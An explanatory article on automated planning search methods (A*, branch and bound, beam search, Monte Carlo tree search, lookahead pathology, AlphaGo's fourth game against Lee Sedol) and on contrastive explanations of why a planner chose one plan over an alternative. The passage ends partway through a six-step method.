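# What unexplored alternatives reveal about an AI planner's chosen actions

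## Planning, search and the alternatives a planner does not examine

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a sequence of actions before carrying them out. A planner is a system that takes a description of the world and a goal, and looks for actions that lead from the present situation to that goal. Route-finding is a familiar example, and engineers have also used planners to control robots and automate drilling.

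Most planners work by search, building possible plans step by step and comparing them. A problem of realistic size has far too many plans to go through, so a planner nearly always stops with some of them unexamined. This makes it harder to explain why a planner chose one action over another, because the alternative may have come out worse in a comparison or the search may never have reached it.

### Models, plans and search

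A planner searches within a model that describes the world's possible states and the actions that change them. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Problem Solving as Search*, describes the simplest case, in which an agent searches its own representation for a path from the current state to a goal state, so it has the whole sequence of actions before it has to act. Each action in the model has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which hold afterwards.

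Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, use a warehouse model in which two robots move pallets between six shelves. A robot can drive from one shelf to another only if it is at the first shelf, the second is free, and a path joins them. Afterwards the robot is at the second shelf and the first is free. The model also lists the objects, the initial state, the goal and a metric that scores every plan, in this case by the time it takes. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if following it from the initial state ends in a state where the goal holds. The plan for the warehouse has thirteen actions and takes 20.003 units of time, the shortest time possible.

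A smaller example is enough from here on. A robot has to get from a depot to a clinic. It can take one of three routes, each with one stop on the way, and the length of a route is the sum of its two legs.

| Route | First leg | Second leg | Total cost | Estimate of the second leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

To search a model, a planner keeps track of the frontier, the states it has reached but not yet explored. *A Generic Searching Algorithm*, a section of the same textbook, describes this search as a loop. The planner takes one item off the frontier and checks whether it is a goal. If it is, the search returns the path that led there. If not, the planner expands the item by listing the available actions, working out what each one leads to, and adding the results to the frontier. (The textbook keeps whole paths on the frontier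 where others keep states, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Search strategies differ in the rule they use to pick the next item.

For the robot, expanding the depot puts the three stops on the frontier at costs of 3, 4 and 6. The cost of each second leg is still unknown. Expanding the stop on route B then adds a leg of 5 to the clinic, for a total of 9. The loop returns this route only when the route comes off the frontier in its turn, because the first path to reach a goal may end in a high-cost step while a lower-cost path is still on the frontier.

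A planner usually starts without a complete graph of states. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, assume that the algorithm has only a starting point and a rule for producing the successors of any node. The algorithm builds the graph by applying this rule, and a node counts as expanded once the algorithm has applied the rule to it. The model therefore implies the alternatives that the search has not reached, much as axioms imply a theorem, but they are not stored in memory and still have to be derived.

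The last column of the table holds the values of a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from a state to the goal. For journeys by road, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael suggest the airline distance, since no road can be shorter. An estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost is admissible. (In their 1968 paper, they apply the word to algorithms guaranteed to find a lowest-cost path; later authors extended it to the estimates.) The robot's estimates of 6, 4 and 6 are admissible because the true costs are 7, 5 and 6.

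### Why planners stop early

A planner can easily check three routes. But if the robot makes twenty deliveries in a row, with three routes for each, there are 3^20 combined plans, about 3.5 billion. The planner can settle each delivery separately if the deliveries do not affect one another, but even a shared battery makes them interdependent. The number of states also grows exponentially. A task with n yes-or-no variables has 2^n states, according to the lecture slides *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025). With 100 variables, a computer that checked a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

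Clever algorithms avoid much of this work on many problems, but they almost certainly cannot avoid it on all of them. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete for classical planning, in which the planner starts from a known state and every action has a single certain outcome. This puts the problem among the hardest that are solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. As Helmert and Röger point out, no algorithm can therefore solve every classical planning task in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PSPACE are equal. Most computer scientists expect them to differ, though nobody has proved it.

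Bylander describes a procedure for testing whether some plan of up to N steps joins two states. It tries every possible halfway state and applies the same test to each half, down to single steps. It needs to store only about log N states at once, but it may run through the possibilities an enormous number of times. The plan itself may be exponentially long.

Planning remains hard even when any plan will do. *Time and Space Bounds for Planning* distinguishes finding any plan, a shortest plan and a cheapest plan, and all three problems are PSPACE-complete. Simplifying the actions helps little, since Bylander's result still holds when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, the problem is still NP-hard, which makes a fast general method unlikely. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, are still trying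 to settle whether it is any harder than that. Outside classical planning, once a model includes numerical quantities such as fuel, most versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case.

These worst-case results do not show that a particular planner must stop early on a particular task. Bylander accepts that heuristics may solve most instances efficiently, and some families of problems are easy. In the blocks world, a standard test problem about rearranging stacks of blocks, one can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This method finds a plan quickly by ignoring nearly every other plan. However, Bylander cites two proofs that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

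The economist Herbert Simon described the same predicament in people. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, observed that the classical theory of choice requires knowledge of all the alternatives and the ability to compute what follows from each. Real decision makers have to go looking for alternatives and can calculate only roughly. His proposal was that they form an aspiration, a view of how good an alternative they ought to find, and take the first one that meets it. He called this satisficing. The aspiration is not fixed: it rises where good alternatives are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. (Planning researchers use the word a little differently. For Helmert and Röger, satisficing planning means finding any plan, whatever it costs.)

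Suppose the robot's planner generates one route at a time and accepts the first with a cost of 11 or less. If it happens to start with route A, which has a cost of 10, it returns A without examining route B, which has a cost of 9.

One reply is that stopping early is optimal once the cost of search is counted. Simon notes that Stigler argued this in 1961, with search continuing until its cost equals its marginal return, and that Simon himself had shown the same equivalence in 1956. He objects that the decision maker would then have to estimate the cost and return of further search, in a situation already too complicated to calculate. The objection applies fairly well to AI planners, though a planner with good statistics on similar problems might make a passable estimate. Simon's earlier *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* treats limits on computation as givens of the problem, like the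 maximum speed at which an organism can move.

Simon also saw that one can satisfice by finding either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He and his co-workers used the first method to schedule factory production. They assumed that all the costs were quadratic, which made the best decision rule easy to compute. The rule was optimal for the assumed costs but at best satisfactory for the real ones. Simplifying can remove alternatives from a planner's model before the search begins, whereas stopping the search early leaves some of the model's alternatives unexamined.

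### What can be true of an alternative

A plan that the planner did not choose may have gone unchosen for quite different reasons. Six are worth keeping apart.

| Status of the alternative | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in the model | No permitted sequence of actions produces it | A route through a gate that the model lists as locked |
| Examined and found worse | The planner worked it out to the end, and it cost more | Route A, at 10, when the planner has also worked out B, at 9 |
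| Ruled out by proof | The planner did not work it out, but a sound argument shows that it cannot be better | Route C, when the planner already has B: the first leg costs 6 and the rest at least 6, so the total is at least 12 |
| Skipped on an estimate | It looked unpromising, and the planner left it without a proof | Routes A and C, when the planner follows only the stop with the lowest estimate |
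| Never generated | The search stopped before producing it | Route B, when the planner accepts A at 10 and stops |
| Missing from the model | It is possible in the world, but the model omits it | A footbridge that nobody put on the map |

What we can conclude about an alternative depends on its row in the table. If the planner examined route A and found it worse, or proved that C cannot beat B, then B is the better route under the model's costs, though those costs may be wrong. If the planner skipped a route because of an estimate, we can't yet conclude anything about that route's true cost. In the table's example, skipping does no harm because B is the cheapest route anyway. But if the estimate at B's stop had been 7 instead of 4, exceeding the true remaining cost of 5, the same planner would have turned to A or C and dropped the best of the three routes. A plan the search never generated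 may be better than the chosen one, worse, or disastrous, and neither the planner nor its operator has a figure for it.

A larger search budget, meaning more time, memory or samples, can reveal plans that the planner skipped or never generated. But search only combines what the model contains, so the planner cannot find plans that use the footbridge until somebody adds it to the model.

From here on, an unexamined alternative means any possible plan that the search did not follow to its end, for whatever reason. This includes plans that the planner ruled out by proof, although leaving those unexamined does no harm. The reasons a plan goes unexamined can overlap. For example, a planner may rank its frontier by estimated cost and run out of time before it reaches route C. The poor ranking and the time limit both kept the search from C, so the route could fairly be described as skipped on an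 estimate or as never generated.

A finished plan does not show how the planner chose it. The robot's planner prints "go to the stop on route B, then to the clinic". It could have worked out all three routes, or worked out B and proved that the others could not be better. It could also have followed the lowest estimate, or happened to try B first and accepted it. According to Krarup and colleagues, a plan conveys how to reach a goal but not the reasons for the choices in it.

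The same ambiguity arises when a planner returns no plan. If the textbook's loop ends with an empty frontier, the model contains no plan. But a planner also returns nothing when it reaches its time limit, and Krarup and colleagues caution that one cannot then be sure no plan exists. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of the search or a new search aimed at the alternative in question.

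### Planning capability

The resulting plan therefore depends on both the model and the agent that searches it. Krarup and colleagues formalise this by defining the planning capability of an agent, human or machine, as a partial function from planning models to plans. If an agent X has the model Π, then C_X(Π) is the plan that X finds. The function is partial because the agent finds no plan for some models. For an automated planner, the search strategy, the heuristic and the resources allotted to the task determine the function. For a person, it depends on how well they understand the problem and how much patience they have for it.

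Let Π be the model with the robot's three routes. A planner that evaluates every route has C_1(Π) = B. The satisficing planner that begins with A and accepts any route with a cost of up to 11 has C_2(Π) = A. The plans differ even though the model, costs and goal are the same. If a footbridge with a total cost of 7 is added to the model, the exhaustive planner returns the footbridge instead, and this time only the model has changed. When a planner and a person disagree about what to do, the cause may likewise be a difference in their models, their capabilities or both.

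The satisficing planner has the correct costs in its model and the same goal as the exhaustive planner. It chose A only because it stopped searching just before it would have examined B. Someone who saw only its output could easily conclude, wrongly, that its model assigns A a lower cost than B, or that its goal includes something A offers and B does not.

The definition is slightly idealised, because a function always gives the same output for the same input, while a planner that samples at random, or stops after ten seconds on a busy computer, may not. The definition applies to such a planner only if its capability includes the random seed and the computation actually done. The function also specifies only which plan the planner returns, not what happened to the alternatives during planning. Given the robot's model, the exhaustive planner and the planner that follows the lowest estimate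 both return B. The exhaustive planner compared B with A and C, while the other would have missed B if a single estimate had been too high.

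## How search methods leave alternatives unexamined

Some search methods recover from one bad estimate, and others skip an alternative only when they can prove that skipping it does no harm.

### A* and the effect of a bad estimate

A* (pronounced "A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced in their 1968 paper, ranks each state on the frontier by f = g + h. Here g is the cost of reaching the state and h is the heuristic's estimate of what remains, so f estimates the total cost of the cheapest plan through that state. The planner always takes the state with the lowest f next. For the robot at the depot, the three stops have these values:

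| Stop on route | Cost so far (g) | Estimate (h) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The planner expands B first, which puts the clinic on the frontier at a cost of 9 with nothing left to pay. The clinic now ties with the stop on route A. If the planner breaks ties in favour of a goal, it returns route B at once. It has not worked out the second leg of A or C, and it has no need to. The estimates are admissible, so any plan through A's stop costs at least 9 and any plan through C's stop at least 12, and neither can lead to a plan cheaper than 9. (If the tie goes the other way, the planner expands A, finds the clinic at 10 and still returns B.)

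How much A* leaves unexamined depends on the heuristic. Estimates of zero are also admissible, but they would give the three stops f values of 3, 4 and 6, and the planner would expand all of them before it accepted the clinic at 9. Admissible estimates closer to the true costs let it skip more, with the same guarantee.

If the estimate for B is raised from 4 to 8, it exceeds the true remaining cost of 5, so the heuristic is no longer admissible, and f for B becomes 12. The planner expands A at 9 and finds the clinic at 10, which is now the lowest value on the frontier. It therefore returns route A and never expands B, even though the route through B costs 1 less. The proof fails because 12 is not a lower bound on the cost of going through B.

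A smaller overestimate would not have kept the planner from examining B. With an estimate of 5.5, B has an f of 9.5, so the planner examines it before accepting the clinic at 10. A* is certain to miss the route only when the estimate is above 6. For the same reason, a planner with a known limit on its overestimates can still guarantee that the plan costing 10 is within a known amount of the cheapest plan.

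### Pruning that keeps a best plan

Branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig proposed in 1960 for discrete optimisation problems, gives a similar guarantee. The planner stores the cost of the best complete plan it has found. It divides the remaining plans into groups, computes a lower bound on the cost of the plans in each group, and discards any group whose bound is no lower than the stored cost.

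Suppose the robot's planner works out route A first, with a total of 10. The bound for C is 12, so the planner discards C. The bound for B, with its original estimate, is 8, so the planner has to continue, and it finds the plan with a total of 9. The satisficing planner of the previous section stopped at A, but branch and bound can't stop until its bounds rule out every remaining plan. Without those bounds, it would have to check every plan.

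In a two-player game, the planner has to allow for its opponent's replies. Minimax search does this by assuming that each side plays its best move. Alpha-beta pruning chooses the same move but skips many of the positions. Suppose the planner has found a move that guarantees it a score of 5, and the first reply it examines to a second move limits its score to 3. It can drop the second move immediately, because the opponent's other replies cannot raise that move's value. The 3 in the program's log is therefore only an upper bound, and the move's true value could be 3 or −100.

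Symmetry pruning removes plans that are copies of one another. If ten identical robots wait at the depot and each has to make one of ten deliveries, swapping the robots turns one plan into 10!, or 3,628,800, plans with equal costs. The planner can keep one and discard the rest without losing anything if the robots really are identical. If one has a worn battery that the model omits, the planner treats plans as equal when they actually differ.

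These methods are guaranteed to keep a best plan, but there may be several. Robot 1 may get the delivery to the clinic only because the program numbers its robots from 1. Ordinary ties have the same effect. If the second leg of route C were 3 instead of 6, B and C would both total 9. Branch and bound discards a group whose bound equals the lowest total so far, so it would return whichever route it found first. Its choice of B would reflect the order of the search and would not show that B is better than C.

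### Pruning that can lose the best plan

Beam search keeps only the k most promising states at each step and permanently discards the others. With the original estimates and a beam width of one, the robot's planner keeps B and returns the best route. If the estimate for B is 8 instead, it keeps A and returns the route costing 10. A* also returns that route with these estimates, but it leaves B on the frontier, where a longer search would reach it. Beam search has discarded B, so the planner can recover it only by starting again with a wider beam.

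Even a beam of two can miss the best route here. The planner keeps A at 9, but B and C tie for second place at 12. If it also keeps B, it finds the best route; if it keeps C instead, it returns A. The order in which the model lists the routes breaks the tie, and so decides whether the robot takes a route costing 9 or one costing 10.

A depth limit cuts off every plan after a set number of steps, and the planner either estimates the rest or ignores it. A robot that considers only the next leg will take route A, which has the shortest first leg. A time limit leaves out whatever the planner has not yet reached, which may differ between runs.

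Local optimisation starts at the other end, with a complete plan. The planner tries small changes, keeps any that lower the cost, and stops when no small change helps. Engineers often use it for continuous problems, such as smoothing the path of a robot arm, where there are infinitely many plans. Suppose the robot can leave the depot in any of seven time slots, and the journey takes this long in each:

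| Departure slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 10 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The planner compares its current slot with the ones on either side and moves to the better neighbour if that is an improvement. If it starts at slot 1, 2 or 3, it ends at slot 2, with a journey of 8 minutes. If it starts anywhere else, it ends at slot 6, with a journey of 4 minutes. Stopping at slot 2 shows only that slots 1 and 3 are worse.

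The usual remedy is to restart from several random points. Here a random start ends at the wrong slot with probability 3/7, and three independent starts all do so with probability (3/7)³, or about 8%. On a real problem, nobody knows these proportions in advance. If very few starting points lead to the best plan, hundreds of restarts may miss it.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Go has too many moves at each turn for minimax to look far ahead, and for a long time nobody had a good heuristic for it. Monte Carlo tree search avoids this problem by sampling. It builds a tree of positions by repeating one cycle many times. In each cycle, the planner descends the tree, choosing an action at each level, until it reaches a new position. It evaluates that position, perhaps by playing the game out at random, and adds it to the tree. It then adds the result to the running average of every position it passed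 through.

The most common version, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), chooses the action with the highest value of

mean value + c√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of those visits that took the action in question, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The mean draws the search towards actions that have done well. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has seldom tried.

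Suppose a planner has run 1,000 simulations from a position with three moves, and c is 0.3. The letters now stand for these moves instead of the robot's routes.

| Move | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| B | 20 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| C | 80 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

The next simulation goes to A, and so do many after it. If A's mean stays at 0.60, B's score will not overtake A's until the planner has run about 14,600 simulations. A planner limited to 10,000 simulations will act without simulating B again.

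The evidence against B is weak. If each simulation ends in a win or a loss, a mean of 0.40 is 8 wins in 20, and a move with a true win rate of 60% would win 8 or fewer in about one of every 18 sets of 20 simulations. The early simulations may also have followed B with poor moves, in which case the average is an unreliable estimate of B's value when good moves follow it.

A different value of c could change which action the planner simulates next. *Unveiling Interesting Insights* (Totis, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2025) gives √2 as the typical choice when values lie between 0 and 1. With c = √2, B would score 1.23 and A 0.72, so B would get the next simulation. Whether the planner simulates B again can therefore depend on a tuning constant that has nothing to do with B or the planner's goal.

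The formula also ranks only the actions on the planner's list. Totis and colleagues built a system that searches for interesting patterns in tables of data, where the ways to filter, combine and group the columns are practically endless. One of their methods, progressive widening, starts with a few actions at each state and adds another whenever N^α, rounded down, is at least the number of actions already there, where N is the number of visits to that state. With α = 0.5, a state would have about ten actions after 100 visits and about thirty after 1,000. Leaving an action out is often harmless in their system, because the planner can take it further down the tree. Grouping is an exception, because once the planner has grouped the table by one column, it cannot group by another anywhere below that point.

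### Traps and slow convergence

Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who introduced UCT in 2006, proved that it identifies the best action if it runs for long enough. An action's bonus keeps growing while the search isn't trying it, so the search always returns to it eventually.

A search can take an extremely long time to find the best path. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a tree with two actions at every node, in which one path of D steps leads to a reward of 1. With D = 20, leaving the path at the first step earns 0.95, leaving at the second earns 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last. A simulation that follows the path further therefore earns less than one that leaves at once, unless it reaches the end. The search spends nearly all its time on the branch worth 0.95, and it favors the early exit in the same way at each later node on the path.

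Coquelin and Munos trace this to the bonus. The formula treats the results below a node as independent draws from a fixed distribution, but that distribution changes as the search changes its choices further down. The mean plus the bonus may therefore not be an upper limit on the node's value.

They conclude that the number of simulations needed to reach the reward of 1 grows super-exponentially with depth. For a variant with a larger bonus, they calculate more than 10^156,837 simulations at a depth of 20. That figure is unreliable. The derivation squares a quantity repeatedly but adds up exponents of 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, where repeated squaring gives 1 + 2 + 4, and with the correct sum the bound becomes trivial. The broader conclusion does not rest on that calculation alone, since *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) takes up the same worst case. ("Regret" is the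 reward that a search forgoes by trying worse options.)

A larger bonus near the root makes the search safer, but Coquelin and Munos show that the search then samples both first actions almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth. They also propose a method that cuts off branches early, assuming that plans within a branch have similar values. The cuts are safe with high probability if this assumption holds, but it fails for a branch with one excellent plan among many poor ones.

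Chess provides some evidence of how often search algorithms run into trouble in practice, which a tree designed to defeat an algorithm cannot show. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, define a level-k search trap as a position, reached by a player's own bad move, from which the opponent can force a win in k moves. They checked 200 grandmaster games and found such a trap within easy reach in roughly 12% of positions 47 turns into the game, counting each side's turns separately. In 200 partly random games, the share was as high as 15%. They expect such traps to be very rare in Go, where games hardly ever end abruptly.

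They then tested whether UCT could detect the traps. A minimax search that looks k + 1 turns ahead always finds a level-k trap, so they let UCT process as many positions as that search does. Every trap move below leads to a certain loss, so its correct value is −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's value for the move it ranked best | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
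| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT could barely distinguish a losing move from its favourite. These are single boards, one for each level, but a further test rules out the easy explanation that UCT had simply not visited the trap enough. Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap, so that every simulation passed through it. The value for the level-3 trap soon fell to −1. For the deeper traps it stayed above −0.15, even with ten times the search that minimax needs. (In some runs UCT did find the level-7 trap after about five times minimax's effort, and in several it did not.)

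Minimax to a fixed depth misses whatever lies beyond its limit. UCT can follow a promising line for twenty turns and still overlook a refutation within the first seven. In a level-7 trap, where there was a forced win within seven turns, UCT spent nearly 95% of its time on positions deeper than that.

The experiment tested UCT as it stood in 2010, and tree search can still play chess well despite the weakness. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind chess program that combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network, reached superhuman strength.

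### When more search gives worse decisions

In the 1980s, researchers studying minimax found artificial games in which searching deeper led to worse moves, an unexpected effect known as lookahead pathology. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) asked whether it could also occur in UCT.

Nguyen and Ramanujan designed a family of two-player games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. At γ = 0 every move by a winning player keeps the win, and at γ = 1 only one does. The games are 50 turns deep, and UCT evaluates positions with noisy scores that they modelled on those of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

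For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games and ran UCT for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. They measured how often UCT chose a correct first move and compared each result with the accuracy after 10 iterations.

With γ = 1, more search made the decisions worse regardless of the number of moves per turn, the source of the scores or the value of c. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per turn and c was high. With γ = 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

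The cause is that UCT values a move by the average of the positions below it. In the simplest case, with two moves per turn and γ = 1, 100% of the positions one turn after the correct first move are wins for the planner, against 50% after the wrong one. After two turns the shares are 50% and 25%, and the gap keeps halving, so that after five turns they are 69% and 66%. The two averages therefore differ in a small tree, where most positions are close to the root, but are almost the same in a large tree that has spread out evenly, where most positions are deep.

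Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that with γ = 1 this happens even if UCT knows the true value of every position it visits. Their proof requires c to be at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), where N is the number of iterations. For 1,000 iterations, the minimum is about 8,500, far above any value in normal use, so the proof covers only a search forced to spread out almost perfectly evenly. The experiments are more relevant in practice because they show the same decline at much lower values of c.

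It is still unclear whether real games behave like this. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess by running Stockfish on samples of about 20,000 positions, and 40 to 50% of the positions had a rate above 0.9. The estimate is probably too high because it depends only on which side Stockfish scores as ahead. A move from slightly better to slightly worse therefore counts as giving up a win, although many such games would end in a draw. UCT also showed little pathology in an older family of artificial games, while minimax with alpha-beta pruning did show pathology in the new ones. Nguyen and Ramanujan advise anyone using UCT to plot decision quality against search budget before relying on it.

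Their result also suggests that more exploration may not be enough to correct for a neglected alternative. Coquelin and Munos wanted more exploration near the root so that the search would not miss good branches, but in games with a high critical rate, UCT can visit every first move thousands of times and still rank the moves wrongly.

### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added two neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. The value network estimates who will win from a position. The policy network, trained to predict the moves of strong human players, gives each move a prior probability before any simulation. AlphaGo's version of the selection rule gives each move a bonus proportional to its prior divided by one plus its number of visits.

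Before either has had a visit, a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 therefore has a bonus 3,000 times smaller than a move with a prior of 30%. Plain UCT tries every available action at least once, because the bonus is infinite when n is zero. With a prior, a move can go without a single simulation. (A language model that proposes a few plans for a planner to check narrows the search in a similar way.)

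In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. AlphaGo was ahead in the fourth game until Lee played an unexpected move, number 78, and won the game. A common explanation is that the policy network gave this move such a low prior probability that the search hardly considered it.

DeepMind's article on Google's blog supports part of this. It puts the chance of anyone playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000 and credits the move with winning Lee the game, but it does not mention how AlphaGo's search treated it.

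However, the same article gives the same figure for move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo itself played. A low prior evidently does not always keep a move out of the search. If the move's early simulations go well, its mean value can make up for its small bonus.

The timing of the mistake suggests a second cause. *Human outsmarts AI* (us-patent.info, 2016) reproduces posts in which DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo went wrong at move 79, its reply to Lee. The value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% then, and the estimate collapsed only around move 87. Lee had already played move 78, so the search no longer had to find that move, but it still failed to find a good reply and to judge the position correctly.

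Faulty evaluation was a known problem. Hsu (2020) summarises an interview with David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo. According to Hsu, "holes" in the program's play appeared in roughly one game in five, and Silver had predicted before the match that it might lose a game this way. An interviewer for Communications of the ACM describes AlphaGo's "delusions" as persistent holes in its evaluation. The prior may still have contributed, both by leaving AlphaGo unprepared for move 78 and by steering it away from the right reply. Separating the two causes would require knowing how many simulations move 78 received while AlphaGo was choosing move 77, which none of these accounts gives.

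## Answering "why this action and not that one?"

A person who asks why AlphaGo played move 77 may well have another move in mind, such as one that would have prevented Lee's reply. A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question by giving the reason the planner chose action A rather than a stated alternative B, called the foil.

A different foil can call for a different answer. Krarup and colleagues repeat a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything at all. If someone asks why the robot took route B, "because it is shorter than route A" explains why it didn't take route A, while "because the clinic needs a delivery" explains why it made the trip at all.

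### What people ask about plans

To find out what people want to know about a plan, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants videos of plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, six were "what" and five were "how". The researchers then sorted the questions by the alternative each one implied.

| What the participant questioned | Number of questions |
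|---|---|
| Why the plan includes an action, rather than leaving it out | 75 |
| Why the plan uses one action in a certain state, rather than another | 35 |
| Why the plan leaves an action out, rather than including it | 17 |
| Why two actions come in this order, rather than the reverse | 10 |
| Why an action happens at this time, rather than earlier, later or within some period | 14 |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 |

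By this count, 151 of the questions (89.9%) were contrastive. The study was small and covered only people who already knew the model well. Some of the foils may also have come from the sorting rather than from the participants. In the largest group, the foil is the absence of the action, and one could read almost any "why did the robot do that?" question this way. The study is therefore better evidence that people ask about particular decisions than that they have a particular alternative in mind.

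A foil is often only a condition, such as "avoid route A", and many plans may meet it. The search may have examined only some of those plans. If the robot's planner has evaluated routes A and C but not B, it has found that C costs 12 but has no cost for B, which also avoids A. An answer about the foil as a whole has to cover both B and C.

### How the search determines the answer

The first section set out six ways a plan can go unchosen, and each needs a different answer. The examples below reuse the robot's three routes, with costs of 10 for A, 9 for B and 12 for C.

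| Question | What happened | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why not go through the gate? | Impossible in the model | The model lists the gate as locked, so no plan can use it. |
| Why B and not A? | Examined and found worse | The planner worked out both routes. A costs 10 and B costs 9. |
| Why B and not C? | Ruled out by proof | The planner did not work out C, but C costs at least 12 and B costs 9. |
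| Why B and not A? | Skipped on an estimate | The planner followed the stop with the lowest estimate, which was B's. It had no cost for A. |
| Why A and not B? | Never generated | A was within the limit of 11, so the planner stopped before it reached B. |
| Why not use the footbridge? | Missing from the model | Nobody put the footbridge on the map, so no search of the map could find it. |

The two answers to "why B and not A?" differ, even though the routes and costs are the same, because only one planner compared the routes. By contrast, the locked gate and the missing footbridge look the same from inside the model because no plan uses either. Only someone who checks the model against the world can tell that one route really is closed and the other is open.

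A common error is to compute the foil's cost after the planner has finished and report the difference as the planner's reason. Suppose the planner follows the lowest estimate and returns B, and a user asks why it did not choose A. An explanation program adds up the two legs of A, gets 10, and replies that the planner chose B because B costs 1 less. The arithmetic is right, but the planner never had a total for A, so the difference cannot have influenced its choice.

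One can check this by changing the cost of the foil. If the second leg of A cost 1 instead of 7, the whole route would cost 4. A planner that compares whole routes would then switch to A, but the planner that follows the lowest estimate would still return B, provided the estimates stayed the same.

The error is easy to miss because it only shows when the foil has a lower cost than the planner's choice. If the satisficing planner returns A at a cost of 10 and the user asks about B, the explanation program calculates that B costs 9 and has no cost advantage to report for A. When the foil has a higher cost, the program gives a sensible answer whether or not the planner compared the two. A user who sees several such answers may come to expect the planner to find a better route if one exists.

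### Justifying a plan and explaining the choice

The mistaken answer confuses a justification of the plan with the cause of the choice. A justification shows that B is at least as good as A, given the actions and costs in the model. The cause is something in the search, such as a low estimate, a time limit or the order in which the program listed the routes. A planner can choose a good plan for a reason that has little to do with the plan's quality, or a poor plan for a reason that is easy to state.

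Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, distinguish making sense of a plan from explaining why a planner made its decisions. They do not think users want a retelling of the algorithm. Many planners choose actions that lower an estimated distance to the goal, but a user learns nothing new from "because it got me closer to the goal". For the same reason, they reject an answer that only compares the heuristic values of two actions without translating them into terms the user understands.

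Fox and colleagues think the answer to "why didn't you do something else?" should show that the alternative prevents the planner from reaching the goal or leads to a plan that is no better. Such an answer justifies the planner's choice, although they present it as explaining why the planner did not choose an action. It may be all a user needs to decide whether to follow the plan, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know whether the planner will find the best route tomorrow, when the costs are different.

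A justification also depends on a measure of quality, which the user and the planner may not share. Fox and colleagues note that for problems involving time and quantities, several planners can minimise how long a plan takes, but almost none can minimise its total cost. A user who cares about money may therefore propose a plan that is better by that measure, and the reply should point out that the planner used a different one.

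Krarup and colleagues draw a related line between explanations of the algorithm and explanations of the model. An algorithm-based explanation might display the search tree. A model-based explanation uses only the planning problem and its solutions, so it works with any planner, but as they acknowledge, it cannot directly answer questions about the planning process. Their own method is of this second kind. (A similar distinction, which Baier and Kaisers, in *Explainable Search*, take from Pat Langley, is between process accounts, which describe the decisions made during a search, and preference accounts, which rank the alternatives however the search came across them.)

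A complete answer often needs both parts. For the planner that follows the lowest estimate, it would be, "The planner skipped A because of its estimate. We have since calculated that A costs 10, so B is the better route." Both sentences are true, and the user can see that only the first describes the planner's choice.

### Replanning with the foil

To justify a plan against a foil, someone has to find out how good the foil would be. Fox and colleagues suggest following the original plan up to the point in question, inserting the user's action, and planning again from the resulting state. However, the planner may undo the user's action and return to its original plan. Forbidding it to revisit the earlier state does not fully solve this, because it can still rejoin the original plan a few steps later.

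Krarup and colleagues turn the foil into a constraint on the whole plan instead. Their method has six steps:

1. The program takes the planning problem, the plan and the user's question.
2. It converts the question into a constraint and adds this to a copy of the model.
3. The original planner solves the constrained problem.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model.
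5. The user sees the two plans side by side, with the differences in colour.
6. The user may ask another question, about either the original model or a constrained one.

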